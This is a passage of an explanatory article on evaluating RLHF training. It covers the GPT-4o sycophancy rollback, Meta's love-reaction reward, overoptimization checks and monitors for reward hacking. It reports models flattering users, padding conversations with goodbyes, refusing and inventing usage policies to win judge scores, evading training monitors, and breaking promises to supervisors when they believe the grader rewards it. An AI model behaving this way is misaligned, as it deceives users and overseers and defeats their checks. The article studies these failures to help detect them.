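OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week of the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The programmer Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin". Willison (2025) preferred the longer account OpenAI published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

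OpenAI's engineers build an update by testing many small changes separately, combining them in one model and evaluating the result. Reinforcement learning then uses several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

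Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favor agreeable replies, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably added to the shift toward sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

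A made-up example shows how changes that each pass testing alone can fail when combined. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 lower than a frank one, and each of three changes raises its relative score by 0.4. The flattering reply still scores 0.6 lower with any one change, but 0.2 higher with all three. Under the formula for the ideal policy, with β at 0.05, a deficit of 0.6 makes the flattering reply about 160,000 times rarer, relative to the frank one, than it was in the reference model. A lead of 0.2 makes it about 55 times more common. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, and OpenAI didn't disclose its weights or say whether it used a KL penalty. Still, a modest shift in the balance of rewards can reverse what the model learns, and testing the changes one at a time won't reveal the reversal.

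### What each check found

Before release, OpenAI had these results:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness on fixed prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Favorable |
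| Expert testing | Open-ended conversations with experienced staff | Some testers felt the behavior was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Not yet part of the release process | None |

(An A/B test gives some users the new version while others keep the old one, then compares the two groups.)

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that several candidate versions reached the A/B test and that one, which staff called HH, did best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep the conversation going and validate the user.

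The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI said its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts can be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because a specific problem is a much better reason to delay a release than general unease.

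OpenAI had to weigh favorable numbers against the subjective doubts of a few people, and it launched the update because trial users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, and users complained immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday the company had seen the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours.

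Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to say how much weight such doubts deserve in general. In this case, however, the good results from the other tests were no reason to dismiss them, because none of the offline evaluations measured sycophancy and flattery could only improve the A/B test results.

The A/B test also had a poor baseline. OpenAI went back to the version from late March, known as GG, and that version was sycophantic too. CEO Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot this way. A trial against the previous version measures only the latest step, so a series of successful trials can approve a long drift. (KL to the previous policy has the same limitation.)

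### Clicks, comparisons and expert use

The A/B test and the expert testing measure different things, although they can look like a large and a small sample of the same human opinion.

A thumbs-up is a voluntary reaction to a single reply. Most users never click, and those who do have usually seen no alternative and don't yet know whether the advice works. A side-by-side comparison fixes part of this because both replies answer the same prompt, so neither version benefits from an easier question. But the person who asked still judges on the spot, and may simply enjoy the praise.

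Experts who use a model at length can notice a fault that nobody told them to look for. OpenAI's testers also know its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. But there are few testers, and their impressions don't come as a number with a margin of error, which puts them at a disadvantage in a meeting where all the other evidence does.

In quick ratings, users can even prefer the conversations that do the most harm. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. In rare cases, the conversations undermined users' ability to make their own decisions, and those users rated them positively at first. Similarly, customers' ratings in the shopping experiment fell only after they learned how their purchases had turned out.

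Return visits are also ambiguous, since people come back to both useful and flattering tools. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more to begin with, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, but it is a reason to check further before counting daily use as a success.

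### When the reward is also the test

Thumbs ratings are a weak measure in general, and they were a further problem for the April update because OpenAI used them both as part of the reward and as one of the measurements in its A/B tests.

Fresh ratings from live users can still reveal that a policy is exploiting the model that predicts those ratings, because only the predicted ratings will rise. But fresh ratings can't show whether a highly rated reply is good. If users rate flattery highly, the policy learns to flatter, real ratings rise, and the change looks like an improvement in the A/B test.

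OpenAI didn't list side-by-side preferences or return visits among the new rewards, so these two measures were somewhat more independent. But the same users supplied them, and a taste for agreement would affect all three measures. Only the expert testers were examining the model's behavior rather than reacting to a reply to their own question.

### Meta's training on love reactions

OpenAI published no figures for any of this, but Meta did for a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart from a million replies, oversampling those with hearts to make up a tenth of the data. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model,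 changing only the weight on this "love" reward and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Training included a KL penalty, but they report no KL values.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean love score, offline | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Love reactions in the live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
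| Safety violation rate | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live gains are real, but their size is uncertain. Each version answered about a million prompts, so at a rate of 0.1% the baseline received roughly a thousand hearts. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1% to 19% for the lower weight and from 19% to 37% for the higher one. These ranges are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treat every prompt as independent although one person can write many.

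Across ten earlier models, the average offline love score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the live rate of love reactions. Meta hadn't optimized any of those ten directly for love reactions, so the correlation is little evidence of how well the score predicts them once a policy trains against it. The three new versions provide a rough test. Their offline scores rose by 18% and 33%, and both figures fall inside the intervals for the live gains, so the score still predicted love reactions under this amount of optimization.

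Even so, the policy trained with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had typed only gibberish or "ok". People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. This is causal Goodhart, because goodbyes are correlated with satisfaction but don't cause it. Response length, which is usually the first thing to suspect, changed by no more than 2%.

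Meta's paper reports visible reward hacking only for the higher-weight version. I think this understates the problem in the lower-weight version, which used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and, like the higher-weight version, asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The paper also gives the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little when the zero point is arbitrary. If the scores are in the raw units of the Bradley–Terry fit, drops of 0.07 and 0.25 predict that annotators would prefer the new versions' replies to the baseline's 48% and 44% of the time. A team that looked only at live reactions would have picked the version that lost the most helpfulness. It would also have had no warning about accuracy, because the love reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

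Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with user retention. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation across users doesn't show that training a model to collect hearts would retain more users.

Meta and OpenAI had both trained on quick signs of approval, but the problems they saw were different. Meta's model ended conversations too soon, while OpenAI's testers complained that HH wouldn't let conversations end. Testing only for the symptom that caused trouble last time is therefore not enough.

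### Sycophancy testing after the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems in a model as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The evaluations were overdue, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

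By August 2025 OpenAI was training against sycophancy directly, using graders' sycophancy scores as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early live tests, sycophantic replies from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

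These are large improvements, but the objection to thumbs ratings applies here too. OpenAI trained on a sycophancy score and then reported a sycophancy score, without specifying whether different graders produced the two. Measuring live traffic guards against a policy that behaves well only on the test prompts, but not against a form of flattery that the grader overlooks. Some outside evidence also suggests improvement. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that GPT-4o stayed available until February 2026, when it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

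OpenAI's later system cards focus on harms related to sycophancy. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI made tests of emotional reliance and of replies to delusional users a standard part of its safety review. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) adds long conversations with simulated users, which are suited to finding faults that build up over many turns. That card has no sycophancy score, and the August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may well still test for it internally.

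Test results and live results disagreed again in 2026. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate tripled. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports no such increase in the live experiment. The company launched the model and promised to investigate the disparity, as it had after a similar disagreement in March. The case for launching was better than in April 2025, because the live experiment measured undesirable replies rather than whether users were pleased, and the simulated users were deliberately difficult. But self-harm conversations are a small part of ordinary traffic, and a live experiment can easily contain too few hard ones to show a change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next flagship improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in these simulations.

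OpenAI now also uses a newer method that is closer to what the expert testers did in 2025. Before a release, it replays past conversations with the candidate model and looks for undesired behavior, including new kinds. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common 92% of the time, among behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The users in those conversations were talking to an older model, so a replay presumably can't show how they would respond to weeks of flattery from a new one.

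Anthropic also measures sycophancy in real use. A classifier checked conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged and kept its praise in proportion. It found sycophantic behavior in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7, after training on relationship guidance, showed half as much sycophancy on that topic as Opus 4.6.

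Reducing sycophancy can produce the opposite fault. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Measuring sycophancy alone would have shown only the improvement.

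## Reading the three signals together and planning the human checks

OpenAI had plenty of test results before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but they conflicted, and the company relied on the wrong ones. A team can reduce that risk by deciding before a run starts how it will read each combination of reward, KL and human win rate, how many comparisons it will pay for, and which results will make it stop the run.

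### Six checkpoints from an illustrative log

The numbers in this log are made up. The reward gain is in the reward model's raw units. The starting model's responses average 170 tokens, and labelers compare each checkpoint's responses with them. We treat the win rates as exact for now.

| Checkpoint | Reward gain | KL (nats) | Mean length (tokens) | Predicted win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
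| 1 | 0.30 | 4 | 180 | 57% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 9 | 188 | 61% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 16 | 196 | 65% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 36 | 225 | 71% | 59% |
| 5 | 1.20 | 64 | 270 | 77% | 55% |
| 6 | 1.50 | 100 | 330 | 82% | 48% |

At checkpoints 1 and 2, the predicted and human win rates nearly match. At checkpoint 3, the human win rate peaks at 60%, but the reward predicts 65%. A 60% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, so labelers' preferences reflect about two thirds of the logged gain. That shortfall is no reason to stop training, because the policy is still improving.

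Checkpoint 4 has 50% more reward, but labelers like it no better. Its answers are 32% longer than the starting model's, just past the 30% change that von Csefalvay suggests investigating. Checkpoint 5 has the same win rate as checkpoint 1, but four times the reward gain and 16 times the KL. By checkpoint 6, labelers slightly prefer the starting model, although the reward implies that they would choose the policy 82% of the time.

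Without the last column, a reader would see nothing wrong with the reward or the KL. Reward rises by 0.15 for every unit of the square root of KL throughout the table, so the relationship stays linear, as in Anthropic's 2022 runs.

Reward and KL normally rise together early in a run. They also rise together during overoptimization, so only a check from outside the training loop can distinguish overoptimization from progress.

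Two policies with similar reward and KL can still differ in how their responses are judged. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with a new algorithm on summaries and dialogue. The two algorithms reached similar rewards at similar KLs, but a GPT-4o mini judge preferred the new algorithm's responses at every penalty setting. However, the comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, and a win rate from 32 independent comparisons has a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

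### Joint patterns and what to test next

| Readings | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, KL and win rate up | Real progress, or longer answers that labelers like | Recompute the win rate at equal length, then continue |
| Reward and KL up, win rate flat or down | Overoptimization, different prompts in the log and the human check, or too few comparisons | Run the reward model on the exact responses that labelers compared |
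| KL up, reward flat | Updates that are too large, longer responses, or a reward near its ceiling | Check raw reward, KL per token and the clip fraction |
| Reward up sharply, KL low | A rare response with an extreme score, a faulty KL estimate, or an easy real gain | Read the highest-scoring responses and log the largest log ratios |
| Reward, KL and win rate up, correctness flat | A blind spot that labelers and the reward model share | Grade against an answer key and inspect what the policy and reward model receive as input |

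When the win rate falls, the suggested test takes little extra work because the responses already exist. Anthropic used it in 2022 to distinguish the reward model's errors from a difference in prompts. Reading fifty of the pairs that people and the reward model rank differently will often show what the reward model gets wrong.

When KL climbs while reward stays flat, the extra training is mostly a waste of compute, and the policy may also be losing abilities that the reward doesn't measure. It makes sense to rerun a few general benchmarks before continuing.

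### Designing the human check

Labelers should see two responses to the same prompt, in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends comparing models on the same items because this cancels noise that both models share, such as prompt difficulty. The prompts should be new to both the policy and the reward model and resemble what users will ask.

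The labelers who do the human checks should not be the ones who supplied the reward model's training data, which is a lesson from the copied summaries in 2019. A team with only one pool of labelers can reserve some of them for the checks before collecting any training comparisons.

Length needs its own correction. One simple method is to fit this formula to the individual comparisons:

log-odds of preferring the policy = a + b × log(policy's length / starting model's length)

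When the lengths are equal, the second term is zero and a alone gives the win rate. If b is 0.5, adjusting for the average lengths in the log lowers checkpoint 3's win rate from 60% to 58%, checkpoint 4's from 59% to 56%, and checkpoint 5's from 55% to 49%. Checkpoints 3 and 4 were nearly tied, but the adjusted figures favor checkpoint 3 slightly more, and checkpoint 5 has no advantage once length is accounted for. Both the original and adjusted figures are worth keeping.

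None of this establishes whether the answers are true, so a separate group should check facts with access to sources and without the three-minute limit that Wen and colleagues imposed. Checking 200 responses per checkpoint gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is crude but enough to catch a policy that is mostly guessing. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats expert ratings as the standard on subjects such as safety and mental health.

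### How many comparisons to buy

For a single win rate p, the number of comparisons that gives a chosen 95% margin of error is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

The worst case is p = 0.5, and a margin of 3 points then takes about 1,070 comparisons. Detecting a change between two checkpoints takes more, because both measurements have errors:

n per checkpoint = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

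Here 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change (its "power"). For a fall from 60% to 55%, the formula gives about 1,530 comparisons per checkpoint, or 3,060 for both. With only 300 per checkpoint, a team would miss the same fall about three times in four.

Comparing the two checkpoints directly with each other takes about a quarter as many comparisons as measuring each against the starting model. By the Bradley–Terry formula, win rates of 60% and 55% against the starting model correspond to reward gaps of 0.41 and 0.20. The better checkpoint should therefore beat the other about 55% of the time, and distinguishing 55% from 50% takes only about 750 comparisons in total. This estimate assumes that reward gaps add up, which Bai and colleagues warned may not hold exactly, but direct comparison would still take fewer comparisons even if the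 gap between the checkpoints were considerably smaller than estimated.

These figures also assume independent comparisons. If five labelers judge every pair and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of judgments is the total divided by 1 + 4 × 0.2, so 1,530 judgments are equivalent to 850 independent ones. Spreading the judgments over more prompts, with one per prompt, avoids most of this loss.

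### Spending the comparisons and picking a checkpoint

Collecting 1,530 comparisons for each of six checkpoints would take 9,180 comparisons. Working in two rounds reduces the total to 2,550. In the first round, the team collects 300 comparisons of each checkpoint against the starting model, or 1,800 in all. The margin of error is nearly 6 points, which is small enough to reject a checkpoint like number 6 but too large to rank the leaders. In the second round, the team collects 750 direct comparisons between the two checkpoints whose ranking matters most, usually the apparent best and the latest one still in contention.

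Checkpoints 3 and 4, at 60% and 59%, aren't worth separating, because that would take about 18,000 direct comparisons. Checkpoint 3 is the sensible choice because it is earlier, with lower KL, shorter answers and less training in which it could have picked up an unnoticed flaw.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate also exaggerates that win rate. Suppose all six checkpoints had a true win rate of 60% and the team measured each with 300 comparisons. The highest of the six measurements would average almost 64% by chance alone. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts and reporting only the new figure avoids this bias. Another 1,070 comparisons would be enough, and the whole plan would still take about 3,600, well under half of 9,180.

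Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. Six independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 26% chance of producing at least one. Checking results as they arrive and stopping when they look decisive also invalidates an ordinary margin of error. A team can fix the number of comparisons in advance or use a method built for continuous checking. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) proposes a method that has an AI judge every item and chooses some for people to audit. Its statistical guarantee holds no matter when the team stops.

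### AI judges between human rounds

AI judges are cheap enough to run on every checkpoint. Arawjo's simulations show that treating a judge's verdicts as human ones inflates false positives, even if the judge agreed well with people when it was validated. For many measures of agreement between numerical scores, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". This is likely because a very consistent judge with a slight bias gives a narrow margin of error around a wrong estimate.

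The remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses a small sample of human judgments to estimate the AI judge's bias. Suppose an AI judge gives the policy a 66% win rate over 5,000 comparisons. On a random 500 of them, the policy's win rate is 65% according to the AI judge and 59% according to people. The AI judge overestimates the win rate by 6 points, so the corrected win rate is 60%.

How much this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the AI's scores and people's. With unlimited AI judgments, n human labels are worth up to n / (1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. At a ρ² of 0.4, the minimum Arawjo suggests for a worthwhile judge, about 640 human labels are worth up to 1,070. Arawjo considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use.

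The team has to repeat the correction at each checkpoint, because training can change the judge's bias, sometimes drastically. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as a gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When policies were trained against judges that scored responses directly, the training score rose while the gold score fell, as usually happens. When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score rose too, so the policies appeared to have improved.

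The policies had learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge for the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. A policy based on a small Llama model won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A person who asked for a story and got a refusal would have noticed at once. A KL penalty didn't improve the results, so the researchers left it out by default.

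Adding LLM judges helps less than adding independent ones would, because their errors are correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) discusses how this can reduce a large panel to a few effective votes. For example, 32 judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.5 would be worth about two independent judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives a case in which an AI judge scored a software package 4 out of 5 for robustness and a human expert gave it 1. The paper points out that an optimizer can exploit a consistent error like this leniency.

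AI judges are therefore best for following the trend between rounds of human evaluation. A sudden jump in their scores should prompt someone to read the outputs.

### The accuracy paradox

Before a run, teams often choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is also easy to compute. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 models to answer factual questions and tested them for relevance, factuality and completeness.

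The finding is weaker than its name suggests. Other reward models, rather than people, judged the policies, and these judges were only 70% to 78% accurate. Each sweep also has only one most accurate reward model but many moderately accurate ones, so one of the moderately accurate models would often come out best by chance alone.

Larger experiments support the more modest claim that a reward model's accuracy on a general benchmark is a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy will perform. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), one group of eight reward models had benchmark scores between 55.5 and 68.5, yet the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy.

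Some tests of a reward model predict the trained policy's performance much better than others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. Their accuracy in picking the right response was only weakly related to how well the trained policies did, but a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy performance on one benchmark. A reward model that picks the right response for the wrong reasons will presumably make mistakes once the policy starts producing unfamiliar text.

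During a run, the most relevant measure of the reward model's accuracy is how often it agrees with the latest human comparisons. Each human round provides this without extra labeling, and a drop from one round to the next means that the reward model is getting worse at judging the current policy's outputs.

### Monitors that read activations

Wen and colleagues' probe could barely detect wrong programs, but detectors of specific exploits have done much better in 2026. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a detector before reward hacking appeared. They had a separate language model write cheating and honest solutions to coding problems, fed these to the starting model, GPT-OSS-20B, and trained the detector on its internal activations.

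They then froze the monitor and applied it to a version of the model that had learned to cheat its tests during reinforcement learning. Its token-level AUROC was 0.995. Across 553 responses, it flagged every one that cheated and gave 14 false alarms. Ten of the false alarms involved passages that another AI model had marked as hacking.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on varying shares of reward-hacking examples. Their monitor's average score rose with that share, as a team would want if it plotted the score across checkpoints. On the models trained with such examples, the monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. GPT-4o provided the reference labels for this test, so any labels it got wrong were treated as correct.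 Fine-tuning on ready-made examples is also an easier test for the monitor than reward hacking that develops during reinforcement learning.

Both monitors checked for a behavior that the researchers had described in advance, so neither study shows that a monitor would detect padding or flattery if nobody had thought to include them in the description. A monitor is also more trustworthy as evidence if its score isn't part of the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked once its score became a training penalty, because policies learned to evade it.

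### Testing checkpoints for reward-seeking

Some changes during training don't affect reward or KL. A model may do what its developers want or whatever it believes its grader rewards, and it writes the same responses either way as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. If the probabilities of those responses also match, reward and KL are the same in both cases, and labelers can't tell the responses apart either.

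In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task.

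The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. In a broader test of harmless coding habits, such as which quotation marks to use, four checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the change.

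The result doesn't show how common reward-seeking is after ordinary RLHF on human preferences, since this run had a different purpose. The full method also requires a lot of fine-tuning, because the test of coding habits used 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. The promise test compares only two copies, so a team could run it on an early and a late checkpoint. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, recommends auditing checkpoints this way during training and not only after deployment.

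### Going back, raising β or retraining the reward model

Once the win rate has fallen, the easiest response is to return to an earlier checkpoint, provided someone saved it. In the illustrative log, that means checkpoint 3. The team loses the compute used since then and accepts that more training against this reward model would bring little improvement. The choice of checkpoint should depend on more than one measure. According to Lambert, the team behind the open model Olmo 3 released a checkpoint with better math, coding and reasoning scores instead of the ones that did best on AI-judged chat benchmarks.

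Raising β means paying for another run. The log gives a rough idea of how much to raise it. If reward gain is 0.15 × √KL, then the gain minus β × KL is greatest when

KL = (0.075 / β)²

The policy settles at a KL of 100 nats with a β of 0.0075, and at 16 nats with a β of about 0.019. Doubling β cuts the final KL to a quarter, so small changes matter. But the policy at 16 nats would probably be about as good as checkpoint 3, because the KL penalty worked like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' simulations. A higher β is therefore mainly useful for future runs with the same reward model.

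Retraining the reward model is the only one of these responses that can raise the peak. It is also the slowest, since labelers have to compare fresh outputs from the current policy and the team then has to retrain both models, preferably starting the policy from the reference model. The team can add comparisons from the human check to the new training set, but those comparisons then no longer count as an independent test. New labels from the same people won't help if they share the reward model's fault. In that case, the team has to change the instructions, the labelers or the time they get.

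### Stopping rules

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computing platform on which 60% of RLHF runs overoptimized and 40% kept improving, and compared three rules for ending a run early.

| Stop when | Overoptimized runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| An outside quality score falls twice in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| The training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
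| The run is half finished | 100% | 64.5% |

How often the checks ran also mattered. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned compute, compared with less than 1% when evaluating after every 30%.

These results strongly favor an outside score, but scores in the simulated healthy runs kept rising and had little noise. Human win rates are noisier, and real quality often levels off near its peak. Even if six checkpoints are equally good, their measured win rates will fall twice in a row about half the time by chance. A better rule for human data is to stop when labelers prefer the best earlier checkpoint to the current one in a direct comparison large enough to trust.

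A KL limit is far simpler because it needs no labelers, but used alone it can stop a run too early. In the illustrative log, a limit of 10 nats would end training soon after checkpoint 2, at a win rate of 58%. Measured as a reward gap, that loses about a fifth of the improvement available at checkpoint 3. With a better reward model, the peak could lie at several times that KL, and the loss would be larger. Chen and colleagues interrupted training whenever KL passed a threshold, yet on two of their three tasks the reward model that produced the best policy also led to a higher average KL than the most accurate one did. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty held the policy back, and GPT-4 judged the policy better when a run was instead stopped with the help of a reward-hacking detector.

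A KL limit can also stop a run too late, or never, if the policy finds a rare exploit that barely changes average KL. KL is more useful for scheduling human checks. Reward tends to rise with the square root of KL, so checks at 4, 16, 36 and 64 nats would be evenly spaced in reward. In the illustrative run, the check at 36 nats would already show that labelers had stopped seeing any improvement.
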